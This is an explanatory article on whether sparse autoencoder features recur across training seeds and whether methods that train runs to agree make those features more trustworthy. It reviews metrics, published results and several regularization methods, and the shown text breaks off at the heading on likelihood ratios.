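# Training Runs to Agree, and Whether Their Agreement Shows That Features Are Real

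## What is a feature, and why do repeated runs disagree about it?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal activity. Much of the work since 2023 has gone into breaking that activity down into "features", each of which ideally stands for one thing, such as a topic, a grammatical role or a variable that the network keeps track of. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained on the first network's activity. Researchers who train the same SAE twice, changing only its random starting values, often get two different sets of features. Some newer methods address this by training the runs to agree. Whether the resulting features deserve more trust, or only reflect that training, depends first on what a feature is and how agreement is measured.

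### Activations, directions and the sparse autoencoder

Each layer of a language model turns every token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an activation vector. In Pythia-160M, a small open model that researchers in this area often use, the list has 768 numbers, so each activation vector is a point in a 768-dimensional space. A feature is a direction in that space. The idea behind the method is that the further an activation vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the corresponding property is present.

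Individual neurons make poor features because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. The standard hypothesis about why is superposition. A 768-dimensional space has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. If only a few properties are present at any moment, a network can store many more features than it has dimensions, with a little interference between them. Researchers then can't read the features off individual neurons and have to find the directions that represent them.

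An SAE looks for them by rebuilding each activation from a few entries of a long learned list. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, write the common "TopK" version as

x̂ = D · TopK(Ex + e) + d

Here x is the activation. The encoder, a matrix E with a bias e, computes one score for each of the SAE's hidden units, or latents. The TopK step keeps the k largest scores and sets the others to zero. The decoder D multiplies each remaining score by that latent's direction, then adds the results and a second bias d to produce the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts E, e, D and d to minimise the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². An older design replaces TopK with the ReLU function, which sets negative scores to zero. It also adds an "L1" penalty to the loss, proportional to the sum of the latents' activations, which pushes most of them to zero.

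The columns of D are the SAE's dictionary, and each column is a candidate feature. The loss measures only how well a few columns at a time can rebuild the activations, not how the network later uses those activations.

### Four things "real" can mean

People who call a feature real may mean any of four things. The first is that the direction helped generate the data, meaning that the activations are sums of a few items from an underlying list and the direction is on that list. This list is the ground truth, and researchers have it only when they built the data themselves. The second is that the network causally uses the direction, so that later layers read it and a change along it alters the output in the expected way. The third is only that the direction recurs when training is repeated. The fourth is that the direction is useful to an investigator, either because it has a clear label or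 because it works for steering, which means adding the direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour.

A feature that helps describe a model's activations may not help steer the model. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) used SAEs to sort the steps in language models' written reasoning into categories. They note that SAEs pick out the directions that explain variance in the activations, which need not be the causally important ones, so for steering they trained separate vectors to induce each kind of step. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang and colleagues (2026) selected the SAE features most effective for steering and found that, among those, the correlation between how interpretable a feature is and how well it steers vanished.

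Here, a feature counts as real if it is one of the variables that generate the data or one that the network uses. The question is how strongly recurrence across runs supports either claim. If "real" only meant "recurring", a method that forced runs to agree would make its features real by construction.

### How to compare two dictionaries

A run is one complete training of an SAE, and its seed is the number that fixes its random choices, such as the starting weights. Two runs could learn the same directions but store them in a different order, so column 5 of one dictionary may not match column 5 of the other. Any comparison therefore has to pair up the columns first. The basic measure of how closely two directions match is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles.

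Two runs might each learn three directions in a two-dimensional activation space. Run A's directions are at 0°, 20° and 90°, and run B's are at 10°, 70° and 80°. The cosine similarities between the two runs' directions are as follows.

| | B1 (10°) | B2 (70°) | B3 (80°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (0°) | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| A2 (20°) | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| A3 (90°) | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Nearest-neighbour matching takes the largest number in each row. All three are 0.98, so the mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS) is 0.98, and run B seems to have reproduced run A almost completely. But A1 and A2 are both matched to B1, which one-to-one matching doesn't allow. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, which here is A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and A3 with B3. The average drops to 0.87. Most of this literature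 counts a pair as a match only if its similarity is at least 0.7. By that threshold, A1 and A3 recur but A2 does not.

That average has a name. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, took the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) from research on separating mixed signals and defined it for two dictionaries A and B as

MCC(A, B) = (1/n) · max Σ |⟨aᵢ, bⱼ⟩| / (‖aᵢ‖ ‖bⱼ‖)

where the sum runs over the n matched pairs and the maximum over all one-to-one matchings. The absolute value means that a direction and its exact opposite count as the same. Applied to two runs, the score is the pairwise MCC, or PW-MCC. Applied to one run and the ground truth, it is the GT-MCC.

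PW-MCC can be lower or higher than GT-MCC. Suppose the true features in the example lie at 0°, 45° and 90°. Run A then has a GT-MCC of 0.97 and run B has one of 0.96, so each run is closer to the truth than to the other run. If a third run finds exactly the same directions as run A, the PW-MCC between those two runs is 1, even though A2 is still 25° away from the true feature it should match.

A similarity threshold of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45° between matched features. This is still a meaningful test in hundreds of dimensions, because unrelated directions there nearly always have a similarity close to 0. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, checked this by randomly rotating one of two dictionaries, which keeps its internal geometry but destroys any correspondence with the other. No pair then reached 0.7. They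 also found that, at the smaller values of k that they tried, the activations of a feature and its best match in another run had a median correlation of 0.90, while those of the feature and its second-best match had almost none. So features that match in direction usually fire on much the same inputs too. Lim and colleagues add that this does not show that the two features play the same causal role, which would require intervening on the model.

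Published percentages also depend on how strictly a match is defined. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports a "fraction paired", which requires only a similarity above 0.7 between decoder directions. It also reports a count of "shared features", using a stricter rule from Paulo and Belrose. Under this rule, the encoder and decoder must both pass and must point to the same partner.

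### What happens when only the seed changes

Many researchers had hoped that a network has one objective decomposition into features and that an SAE can find it. A complete list of those features might let someone verify, for instance, that a model will never lie. Paulo and Belrose tested this hope in work first released as a preprint in January 2025. They trained TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of one block of Pythia-160M, over 8 billion tokens of the model's training text. Every run used the same data in the same order, and only the seed differed.

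Two such runs shared 42% of their latents. The matched pairs fell into two groups, one with high similarity and one with low, so the result doesn't depend much on the exact threshold. Paulo and Belrose got similar results with Hungarian and nearest-neighbour matching. They then trained seven more runs and found that about 35% of the latents in a given run appeared in none of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added runs, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline better than one that keeps falling, so some latents would probably remain unmatched even with more seeds.

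On the largest model they tried, Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, the overlap was 30%. Several settings moved it:

- More latents meant less overlap.
- A larger k meant less overlap.
- Longer training meant more overlap.
- On GPT-2, SAEs of the older ReLU kind with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at the same level of sparsity.

The latents that fired most often tended to recur in every run, while the rarest tended to have no match in any other run. However, quite a few unmatched latents fired more often than latents that always recurred, and some unmatched latents had clear interpretations.

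Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the non-convex loss, which has many separate low points. The seed determines which one a run reaches. They suggest that the TopK step adds to the disagreement because the set of active latents changes abruptly when two scores swap ranks. This explains how runs can differ, but not what they differ about. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that the unstable features individually have little effect on reconstruction or prediction. They also found that these features reflect low-dimensional regions that recur across runs, though each run divides the regions differently.

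They conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" rather than a universal list of what the model truly uses. The low overlap is strong evidence against the hope that each run finds the one complete list, at least for large TopK dictionaries, because two runs that had both found it would have matched. It is weaker evidence against any particular feature, since one run may find a true direction that another misses.

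The experimental conditions also favoured agreement. Lim and colleagues point out that their runs were easier to match because they shared a data order, and Paulo and Belrose fixed the order too. Runs can even agree because of a shared setting that nobody noticed. Another group reported matching features between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, using a public collection of SAEs called Gemma Scope. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Gemma Scope team that every SAE in the collection had started from the same random seed, and they think the positive result probably depends on that.

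### Are TopK dictionaries the unstable kind or the stable kind?

Song and colleagues found nearly the opposite for TopK. They trained several kinds of SAE on Pythia-160M, with 16,384 latents and 500 million tokens, and on Google's larger Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents. On both models, the TopK SAEs had the highest PW-MCC, about 0.80, and the standard L1 SAEs had the lowest.

| Kind of SAE | How it keeps most latents at zero | PW-MCC, Pythia-160M | PW-MCC, Gemma-2-2B |
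|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | keeps the k largest scores | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Gated | separates whether a latent fires from how strongly | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| JumpReLU | learns a firing threshold for each latent | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Standard | ReLU with an L1 penalty | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Song and colleagues don't discuss the conflict, perhaps because they attribute the 30% figure to standard SAEs when it came from TopK ones. Differences in measurement explain only part of the conflict. A mean similarity of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of features recur, and PW-MCC compares only decoder directions. But by Song and colleagues' own counts, about 83% of the matched pairs in the Pythia TopK dictionaries had a similarity above 0.58, which is far above 42% even allowing for the lower threshold.

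The settings probably matter more. Song and colleagues tried a range of settings for each kind of SAE and reported the one with the highest PW-MCC. For TopK on Pythia that was k = 20, the smallest value they tried, and Paulo and Belrose would also expect the most overlap at small k. Song and colleagues also used dictionaries half the size of Paulo and Belrose's and trained them on a different part of the network. Latents that rarely fire lower the average, and the standard SAEs had many more of them than the TopK ones. Neither study isolates which of these differences reverses the ranking. JumpReLU's score rose from 0.49 on one model to 0.74 on the other, which suggests that architecture alone doesn't determine the ranking.

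Results that Lim and colleagues reported in November 2026 show how much one setting, k, can change the share of features that recur. With TopK SAEs of 8,192 latents on Pythia-70m, a still smaller model, 64% of features recurred in all three runs at k = 64, 56% at k = 128, and 3% at k = 256. Most latents at k = 256 had stopped firing altogether, but even among those still firing, only about 16% recurred. A claim that TopK SAEs are stable or unstable therefore means little without k and the dictionary size.

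Very small SAEs can agree nearly completely across runs. Venhoff and colleagues applied Paulo and Belrose's protocol to one of their reasoning-step SAEs, which had just 15 latents and worked on activations averaged over whole sentences. Across the ten pairs of runs from five seeds, 93.3% of the features matched, with a mean similarity of 0.886. They conclude that the geometry of the activations, and not the seed, determines their categories. That seems right about the seed, but it doesn't show that the network uses those 15 directions. An SAE with far fewer latents than dimensions has to learn the broadest patterns of variation, and those will recur in every run whether or not later layers use them. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, also gives essentially the same answer every time it is run on the same data, yet few people would take that as proof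 that a network computes with principal components.

There is better evidence that matching features at least mean the same thing. Song and colleagues had a language model write an explanation of each feature in a matched pair and then rate the similarity of the two explanations from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.28, and pairs below about 0.11 averaged 1.71, on samples of 20 pairs each. Similarity also depended on frequency. The 127 rarest features in the TopK dictionary had a mean similarity of 0.51 to their partners in another run, while the 33 most frequent had a mean of 0.96. An average similarity of 0.80 therefore describes common features better than rare ones, and a safety researcher may be looking for a rare one.

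### The case for making consistency a standard

Song and colleagues conclude from these results that consistency, their word for stability between runs, should be an "essential evaluation criterion" for SAEs, and that papers should report a score such as PW-MCC alongside the usual figures for reconstruction and sparsity. They argue that findings about a feature are hard to replicate if the feature disappears in the next run, and that labelling thousands of features is wasted work if it has to be redone after each run. They also point out that much existing practice already assumes stability. Someone who steers a model with a feature, or deletes the feature to remove a bias, is treating it as a definite thing.

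Song and colleagues answer four objections. The first is Paulo and Belrose's view that SAE features are merely a pragmatic decomposition, which others support with findings that several incompatible explanations can fit the same model behaviour. Song and colleagues reply that high consistency is attainable, as their 0.80 shows, and that a pragmatic decomposition is more useful when its parts stay the same across runs. The second objection is that good-enough interpretability doesn't need stable features and that fixating on stability would stifle exploration. They answer that a single run is fine for exploring, but that claims about causes or safety need a measured degree of stability. The third is that researchers should instead study circuits, the larger mechanisms that features form together. They respond that a circuit is suspect if its parts change between runs. The fourth is that the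 field will move towards consistent methods anyway, to which they reply that instability is still under-reported and that shared benchmarks would speed up progress.

These are convincing arguments for reporting the score, but the reply to the pragmatic view shows only that runs can agree. The objector's deeper worry was whether there is one correct decomposition for them to agree on. Song and colleagues do think that PW-MCC can stand in for closeness to the ground truth, but they base this on a uniqueness theorem and synthetic data, not on language models. They also argue, rightly, that a feature which keeps emerging across runs is more likely to be something learned from the data than an artefact of one run. But while recurrence rules out the accidents of a particular seed, it can't rule out a mistake that all the runs make for a common reason, such as the same data, objective or architecture.

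All the figures so far are measured agreement, meaning that the runs were trained independently and compared afterwards. But Song and colleagues had already begun to select for agreement when they chose the settings with the highest PW-MCC. They say one advantage of such a score is that it gives researchers an incentive to develop more reliable methods, and they suggest exploring explicit "consistency regularizers", extra terms in the loss that favour consistent features. With such a term, the agreement becomes rewarded agreement because the runs are trained to reach it, and a high score partly measures how well the optimiser minimised the loss.

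## How can training make runs agree?

In *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024) trained several SAEs side by side and added a loss term that shrinks as their dictionaries become more alike. They published this method, Mutual Feature Regularization (MFR), before Song and colleagues suggested consistency regularizers as future work in 2025. Most methods published since MFR raise agreement in other ways, and the meaning of a high agreement score depends on how the runs came to agree.

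### Reward, selection and restriction

A reward is a term in the loss that compares the runs, which therefore have to train together. The result is rewarded agreement.

In selection, researchers train the runs separately, then compare them and keep the features that several runs found. Gerasimov and colleagues, for example, pooled recurring features from separate runs and used them as the starting point for a new SAE. Training did not push the original runs to agree, so each recurrence is still an observed agreement between them. However, the final dictionary is no longer a fair sample of what a single run finds.

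A restriction limits what each run can learn, through an extra penalty, a constraint on the weights or a rule about how training starts. The runs never interact, so agreement between them is measured agreement too. But they all share the restriction, so if it excludes a true feature or favours a false one, it will do so in every run.

A method with "consistency" in its name may not train runs to agree. *C²R* (2026) adds a "cross-sample consistency" penalty, but the samples are different inputs to one SAE, so the loss does not reward agreement between runs.

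### Mutual Feature Regularization step by step

Marks and colleagues hypothesized that a feature is more likely to be a feature of the input if several SAEs learn it than if only one does. They found this correlation on synthetic data with known features, and concluded that training SAEs to learn similar features should push them towards real ones. The idea comes from co-training and mutual learning, earlier techniques where models improve by agreeing with one another. However, the correlation was found in SAEs trained independently, and it might not hold once the loss rewards similarity.

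The method has four steps:

1. Start N TopK SAEs on the same activations. Each SAE uses a single weight matrix for both jobs, so the decoder is the encoder transposed.
2. Early in training, check how many latents are inactive. If all n latents fired equally often, each would be active on a share k/n of the inputs. One measure that Marks and colleagues used takes each latent's deviation from that share, divides it by the share, and averages over the latents, so a latent that never fires contributes 1. If an SAE exceeds a threshold, restart it from new random weights. Bad starts often show up within the first 100 training steps.
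3. Add a penalty for dissimilarity to the reconstruction loss.
4. Raise the penalty from zero to full strength over the first 100 steps. This warm-up stops the dictionaries from becoming too similar before they have learned much, and it permits a penalty large enough to make them converge later.

The penalty is

α / (N choose 2) · Σ (1 − MMCS(W⁽ⁱ⁾, W⁽ʲ⁾))

where the sum runs over all pairs of SAEs, W⁽ⁱ⁾ is the weight matrix of SAE i, and α sets the strength. Dividing by "N choose 2", the number of pairs, turns the sum into an average. MMCS is the nearest-neighbour score from the previous section.

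Suppose two SAEs each have two latents in a two-dimensional space. SAE A has directions at 0° and 60°, and SAE B at 20° and 90°. A's 0° direction is closest to B's 20° direction, with a similarity of 0.94, and A's 60° direction to B's 90° direction, with a similarity of 0.87. The MMCS is therefore 0.903, and 1 − MMCS is 0.097. With α = 3, the value that Marks and colleagues used on synthetic data, the penalty is 0.29. If training turns A's second direction from 60° to 70°, the penalty falls to 0.18. The penalty reaches zero when every direction in A coincides with some direction in B.

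The formula doesn't require a one-to-one match. If both of A's directions moved to 20°, the penalty would also be zero, even though A would have no direction near B's at 90°. Only the reconstruction loss discourages this, since an SAE with two identical latents wastes one of them.

The formula also contains no activations. If the true features in the example lay at 0° and 90°, but two SAEs both learned 10° and 75°, the penalty would be zero. So the penalty can't distinguish true directions from false ones by itself. It can help only when combined with the reconstruction loss, for example if a false direction that works for one SAE would make the others' reconstructions too inaccurate for them to adopt it.

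Restarting the SAEs is separate from rewarding agreement, since it only discards bad starting weights. Restarts may also account for much of the effect. On the synthetic data, the final reconstruction loss differed by only 2.4% between restarts alone and restarts with the penalty. The experiments on real data don't test the two separately.

### What the GPT-2 and EEG results show

For their main test on a language model, Marks and colleagues used the outputs of GPT-2 Small's first MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. They trained five SAEs with MFR and five without it, all with 3,072 latents, on 2 million tokens. That is a very short run for this literature. Paulo and Belrose, for example, trained their SAEs on 8 billion tokens.

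The five SAEs in each group also differed in k, so MFR rewarded agreement between SAEs with different levels of sparsity. The stability problem, however, concerns SAEs that differ only in their seed. Each group had only one SAE for each value of k, so the results don't show how much the figures would vary if someone repeated the experiment.

| k | Reconstruction loss without MFR | Reconstruction loss with MFR | Change from baseline | Cross-entropy without MFR | Cross-entropy with MFR |
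|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.00160 | 0.00132 | −17.5% | 10.80 | 10.12 |
| 12 | 0.00135 | 0.00121 | −10.4% | 10.30 | 9.78 |
| 18 | 0.00122 | 0.00116 | −4.9% | 9.74 | 9.37 |
| 24 | 0.00112 | 0.00114 | +1.8% | 10.51 | 10.14 |
| 30 | 0.00105 | 0.00114 | +8.6% | 10.53 | 9.62 |

The abstract reports that reconstruction improves by "up to 21.21%", which is the drop in loss at k = 6 divided by the new loss. Dividing by the baseline loss, as is usual, gives 17.5%. The same change lowers the average improvement over the five SAEs from the published 5.66% to about 4.5%.

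Reconstruction improved for the three sparsest SAEs and got worse for the other two. Without MFR, the loss at k = 30 was about a third lower than at k = 6, but with MFR it was only 14% lower. A plausible explanation is that the penalty pulls all five dictionaries towards a compromise. The sparsest SAEs would then benefit from directions the others found, while the densest would lose some of the detail that a larger k allows. If so, the gain at k = 6 shows that a sparse SAE can learn something useful from a denser one, but not that either has found the true features.

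Marks and colleagues also replaced the MLP's outputs with each SAE's reconstruction and measured GPT-2's cross-entropy, which is lower when the model gives the actual next token a higher probability. MFR did better at every k, by 3.5% to 8.6%. But with the MFR reconstructions in place, GPT-2 scored between 9.4 and 10.1, compared with 3.12 for the intact model and about 10.8 for a model that guesses uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. It had therefore lost most of its ability to predict text. When both reconstructions do this much damage, comparing them gives little evidence about which one has captured the variables that GPT-2 uses.

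Comparing the reconstructions with "zero ablation", a more common way to report such results, would have hidden the problem. Zero ablation replaces the layer's output with zeros, which here raises the cross-entropy from the intact model's 3.12 to 132.27, far worse than uniform guessing. On that scale, all ten SAEs recover between 94% and 95% of the loss, with or without MFR.

The second real dataset consisted of electroencephalography (EEG) recordings, which measure electrical activity at the scalp. The SAEs had 4,096 latents and values of k from 12 to 60. Again the three sparsest SAEs improved, by at most 6.67% on the published calculation, and the densest got worse, by 4.04%. The average gain was 1.8%. Marks and colleagues suggest that the gain was smaller because MFR suits data with superposition, for which there is no comparable evidence in EEG. They used EEG to show that the method works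 outside interpretability. Because the recordings don't come from an artificial network, the results can't show whether MFR finds the features that such a network uses.

It isn't clear that MFR made the GPT-2 dictionaries agree, because Marks and colleagues don't report the MMCS between them. They do report how far each decoder matrix is from that of the k = 6 SAE, and the MFR dictionaries tended to be further from it than the baseline ones. They present this as reassurance that MFR didn't simply make the SAEs copies of one another. But they don't mention pairing up the latents first, and without pairing, two identical dictionaries with their latents in a different order would look far apart. The GPT-2 experiment provides some evidence that MFR helps very sparse SAEs reconstruct activations, but almost none about whether the features are stable or true.

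### Does a reward treat the cause?

Song and colleagues object that MFR "forces alignment between concurrently trained SAEs" and so treats the effect of the problem instead of its causes. Suppose two dictionaries, P and Q, reconstruct the activations equally well. Without MFR, some seeds lead to P and others to Q. MFR makes all the runs in a group reach the same dictionary, but their reconstruction losses are still equal, so a second group with new seeds could reach the other one. The runs within each group would then agree perfectly, but their agreement would be no reason to prefer P to Q.

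However, P and Q may tie for one SAE without tying for all of them. A dictionary that has to work at both k = 6 and k = 30 must meet a stricter requirement than one that only has to work at k = 6, so varying k could in principle rule out some false features. This would be a reason to make the runs in a group as different as possible. The results from Marks and colleagues don't show whether this works, because they trained only one MFR group on GPT-2 and had no second group to compare it with. They acknowledge another drawback, which is the compute needed to train extra SAEs solely for the penalty.

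A newer method, from *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), varies the runs further by training on activations from several different models at once. Each model has its own private latents, and all the models share another set. In addition to the ordinary reconstruction loss, a second loss trains the shared latents to reconstruct the activations without the private ones, which keeps the private latents from taking over the reconstruction. An alignment loss rewards each shared latent for firing on the same inputs, and with similar strength, in every pair of models.

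Unlike MFR, which compares weights, this loss compares how latents respond to data, so two models can't satisfy it merely by storing the same arbitrary directions. Different models are also less likely to share quirks than two SAEs trained on one model. But the models all receive the same inputs, so a latent could respond consistently across them by tracking an obvious input property that is present in every model's activations, even if no model uses it. And since the loss rewards this consistency, finding it in the trained latents isn't independent evidence that the models share a concept.

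### Restrictions that leave less room to differ

Most of the newer work tries to remove the ties between dictionaries, which is closer to what Song and colleagues wanted. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), one tie involves PC1, the direction in which the activations vary most. A single latent pointing along PC1 can rebuild that component exactly, but so can several latents that each point partly along it, as long as their components in other directions cancel out.

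To rebuild a PC1 component of length 10, for example, one aligned latent needs an activation of 10. Two latents at 60° to PC1, on opposite sides, need an activation of 10 each, because only half of each one's length lies along PC1. TopK limits the number of active latents but not the size of their activations, so both solutions have zero error and the same loss. There are infinitely many such pairs, and runs with different seeds can learn different ones. Adding an L1 penalty of strength β gives the single latent a lower loss, since its penalty is 10β and the pair's is 20β. When the researchers added this penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2, the runs' directions became more similar, including in their components outside PC1.

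This may help explain why older SAEs with an L1 penalty are sometimes so stable. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several kinds of SAE on GPT-2 and counted a feature as unstable if it recurred in at most 5% of the other runs. At nearly the same sparsity, 9.8% of TopK features were unstable, compared with 0.3% of L1 features. However, the L1 SAEs described the activations less well, explaining only 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK.

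#### Aligned training

*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) restricts the relation between a latent's encoder row and its decoder column. The "alignment score" is the inner product of the two. In ordinary SAEs, the scores cluster near 0 and near 1. Latents with higher scores tended to have closer matches in another SAE (a correlation of 0.65) and to be easier to interpret (0.32).

A simple case justifies a score of 1. If an SAE with one latent and no biases rebuilds an activation x perfectly, then x must be some multiple c of the decoder direction d. The latent's activation is the inner product of the encoder e with x, which is c(e · d), and the reconstruction is that number times d. For the reconstruction to equal cd, e · d must be 1.

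Aligned training imposes this on every latent. It replaces the encoder row with a freely trainable vector a, and computes the actual encoder as

e = a + ((1 − a · d) / ‖d‖²) · d

For instance, if d is (1, 0) and a is (0.3, 0.5), the formula adds 0.7 times d to a and gives e = (1, 0.5), whose inner product with d is 1. Training can still change a and d freely, but the angle between the encoder and decoder directions always stays below 90 degrees. An older, stricter rule makes the encoder and decoder identical. Brzozowski and Chung found that this rule worsens reconstruction, while aligned training improves it.

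They tested stability with TopK SAEs of about 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B. The aligned SAEs were more similar across seeds than standard ones throughout training, but the paper shows this only as a curve and doesn't give a number for the size of the gain. They also measured similarity with MMCS, the more lenient metric.

Part of the improvement may come from "dead" latents, which never fire. About 20% of latents were dead in Brzozowski and Chung's standard ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents. Aligned training reduced this to nearly zero, and it also reduced the number of dead latents in the larger TopK SAEs. A dead latent stays close to its random starting direction, so it will rarely have a match in a run with another seed. Removing dead latents would therefore raise the average similarity even if the others were no more stable than before. Brzozowski and Chung attribute the gain to the tighter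 link between encoder and decoder, but testing this would require a comparison of only the latents that fire.

#### Weight regularization

The number of living latents matters even more in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*. Jedryszek and Crook add an L2 penalty, proportional to the sum of the squared weights, to the ordinary loss. They combine it with two common settings, starting each decoder column equal to its encoder row ("tied initialization") and keeping each column's length at 1. Because the decoder columns have a fixed length, the penalty in effect acts only on the encoder.

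The first test used MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. With tied initialization and fixed lengths, just under 2% of living latents were shared across three seeds under the strict encoder-and-decoder rule. Adding the L2 penalty raised this to 22.5%. But the looser "fraction paired" fell from 48% to 43% in the same experiment, so whether the penalty made the SAEs more stable depends on the measure used.

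On Pythia-70M, the fraction of living latents that were shared by the stricter measure rose from under 2% to about 35%. The looser measure, average similarity to the nearest latent in another run, rose from at most 0.32 to about 0.7. But the penalty also killed most of the dictionary, leaving only 1,699 of 16,384 latents alive at k = 40. Two per cent of 16,384 is about 330, and 35% of 1,699 is about 600, so the number of shared latents perhaps doubled while the percentage rose more than tenfold.

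Jedryszek and Crook themselves suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar features, and that the penalty mostly finds a suitable dictionary size. They did not train such an SAE, the obvious control. Their explanation is likely, since Paulo and Belrose found that smaller dictionaries generally agree more.

They do have some evidence that the surviving features are more useful. Steering with them changed the model's output in the expected way in 13.0% of trials, compared with 6.3% for ordinary features. This comparison leaves out 115 of the 300 regularized features sampled, because they had no valid explanation and so no expected effect to test. If all of those had failed, the success rate would have been 8.0%, only slightly above 6.3%.

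#### Identifiable SAEs

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, start from theory. They call an SAE identifiable if separate trainings on unlimited data would give nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same activations for each input, apart from the order and sign of the latents. They name three obstacles to this and propose a remedy for each:

- TopK keeps only positive scores, so a dictionary often spends two latents on a direction and its opposite. AbsTopK keeps the k scores that are largest in absolute value, which lets one latent serve for both.
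- Latents that fire together may point in similar directions, and then several combinations of them give nearly the same reconstruction. A penalty pushes such latents apart. For two directions with cosine similarity c, it works out at c², so it is zero at right angles and 0.25 at 60°.
- A single matrix multiplication is a crude way to find the best few latents for an input. A "multistep" encoder revises its choice five times.

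The penalty comes from the restricted isometry property, a condition from signal processing. It requires the decoder to roughly preserve the length of any sparse set of activations. Checking every possible combination of latents is infeasible, so Nelson and colleagues impose the condition only on combinations that occur in the data. They prove that if two SAEs meet this condition and reconstruct accurately, and the data produce sufficiently varied combinations of latents, then the SAEs' dictionaries and activations nearly match. The remaining difference shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does.

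They also prove that two encoders with exactly the same directions can rebuild the inputs equally well yet activate different latents, so a stable dictionary isn't enough. They therefore report two kinds of agreement. Dictionary similarity is the PW-MCC under another name. Activation overlap is the number of latents active in both runs for a given input, divided by the number active in at least one.

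On synthetic data with randomly drawn features, the three changes together raised dictionary similarity from 0.606 to 0.999. On real activations they did not work together:

| Version | Error, Pythia-160M | Dictionary similarity, Pythia-160M | Activation overlap, Pythia-160M | Error, DINOv2 | Dictionary similarity, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.217 | 0.836 |
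| AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.235 | 0.862 |
| AbsTopK with penalty | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.237 | 0.846 |
| AbsTopK with penalty and multistep encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.191 | 0.807 |

DINOv2 is an image model. On both models, using AbsTopK by itself gave the most similar dictionaries across runs. The full method had the lowest error but was less stable than the plain TopK baseline. The abstract claims "lower reconstruction error and improved stability", but no version achieved both on real data.

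Nelson and colleagues blame optimisation for the failure of the full method, since its encoder can clearly reconstruct inputs accurately. This failure is compatible with the theorem, which describes what two accurate SAEs would have in common. An error of 0.15 on inputs scaled to length 1 may be too large for the theorem's guarantee to mean much. In the TopK row, the dictionary similarity of 0.81 is close to what Song and colleagues reported, yet the two runs agreed on only about 40% of the active latents for a typical input.

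*Beyond SAEs* (2026) combines similar ideas by dropping the encoder, solving for the best few directions separately for each input, and then updating the dictionary with a penalty on similarity between directions that were active together. Gerasimov and colleagues list further restrictions, such as putting the latents in a fixed order of importance, assigning them target firing frequencies, and training on text that the model itself generated. Archetypal SAEs add another restriction by building each direction from data points, although Brzozowski and Chung attribute the reported stability of these SAEs to a shared starting point.

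### Combining runs that never had to agree

If each run finds only some of the available features, one could also keep the features from every run. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) does this in two ways. "Naive bagging" trains several SAEs from different starting weights and averages their reconstructions, which amounts to joining their dictionaries into one long list. "Boosting" trains the SAEs in sequence, each on the error left by the earlier ones, which encourages them to learn different features. Neither method rewards agreement or removes features that fail to recur.

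Even so, both score well on stability. With eight SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, bagging scored 0.633 and boosting 0.583, while a single "expanded" SAE with as many latents as the whole ensemble scored 0.268. Reconstruction also improved. Bagging explained 97.4% of the variance and boosting 99.5%, compared with 94.8% for the expanded SAE.

The stability score needs careful interpretation because it uses each feature's best match anywhere in four other ensembles, which together contain 32 separately trained SAEs. If a feature has a 20% chance of appearing in any one SAE, it has a 59% chance of appearing in at least one of four and a 99.9% chance of appearing in at least one of 32. Bagging doesn't change the features of the SAEs it combines, so when a bagged ensemble scores higher than a single SAE, as Gadgil and colleagues report, the reason must be that each feature is compared with features from more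 SAEs.

The expanded SAE is a fairer comparison in this respect, since its four other runs offer the same total number of candidates. But it is eight times as large as each member of the ensemble, and large dictionaries tend to be less stable. The result supports training several moderately sized SAEs instead of one huge one, but it doesn't mean that an individual feature from an ensemble is more trustworthy than the same feature from a single run.

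Because bagging keeps every feature, it also ends up with many near-copies of the common ones. Gadgil and colleagues tested whether deleting 20 gender-related features would stop a classifier from using gender to predict a person's profession. Bagging did worse than the expanded SAE on all four pairs of professions, probably because copies of the deleted features remained. Boosting, whose members are less likely to repeat one another's features, did best on all four.

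## When is agreement evidence of truth?

Suppose a researcher finds a feature in one run and then in three more. The feature could still be an artefact, here meaning a direction that neither helped generate the data nor plays a part in the network's computation, because artefacts can recur too. How strongly the recurrences suggest that the feature is real depends on how often real features recur and how often artefacts do.

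### The likelihood ratio

Statisticians express this comparison as a likelihood ratio:

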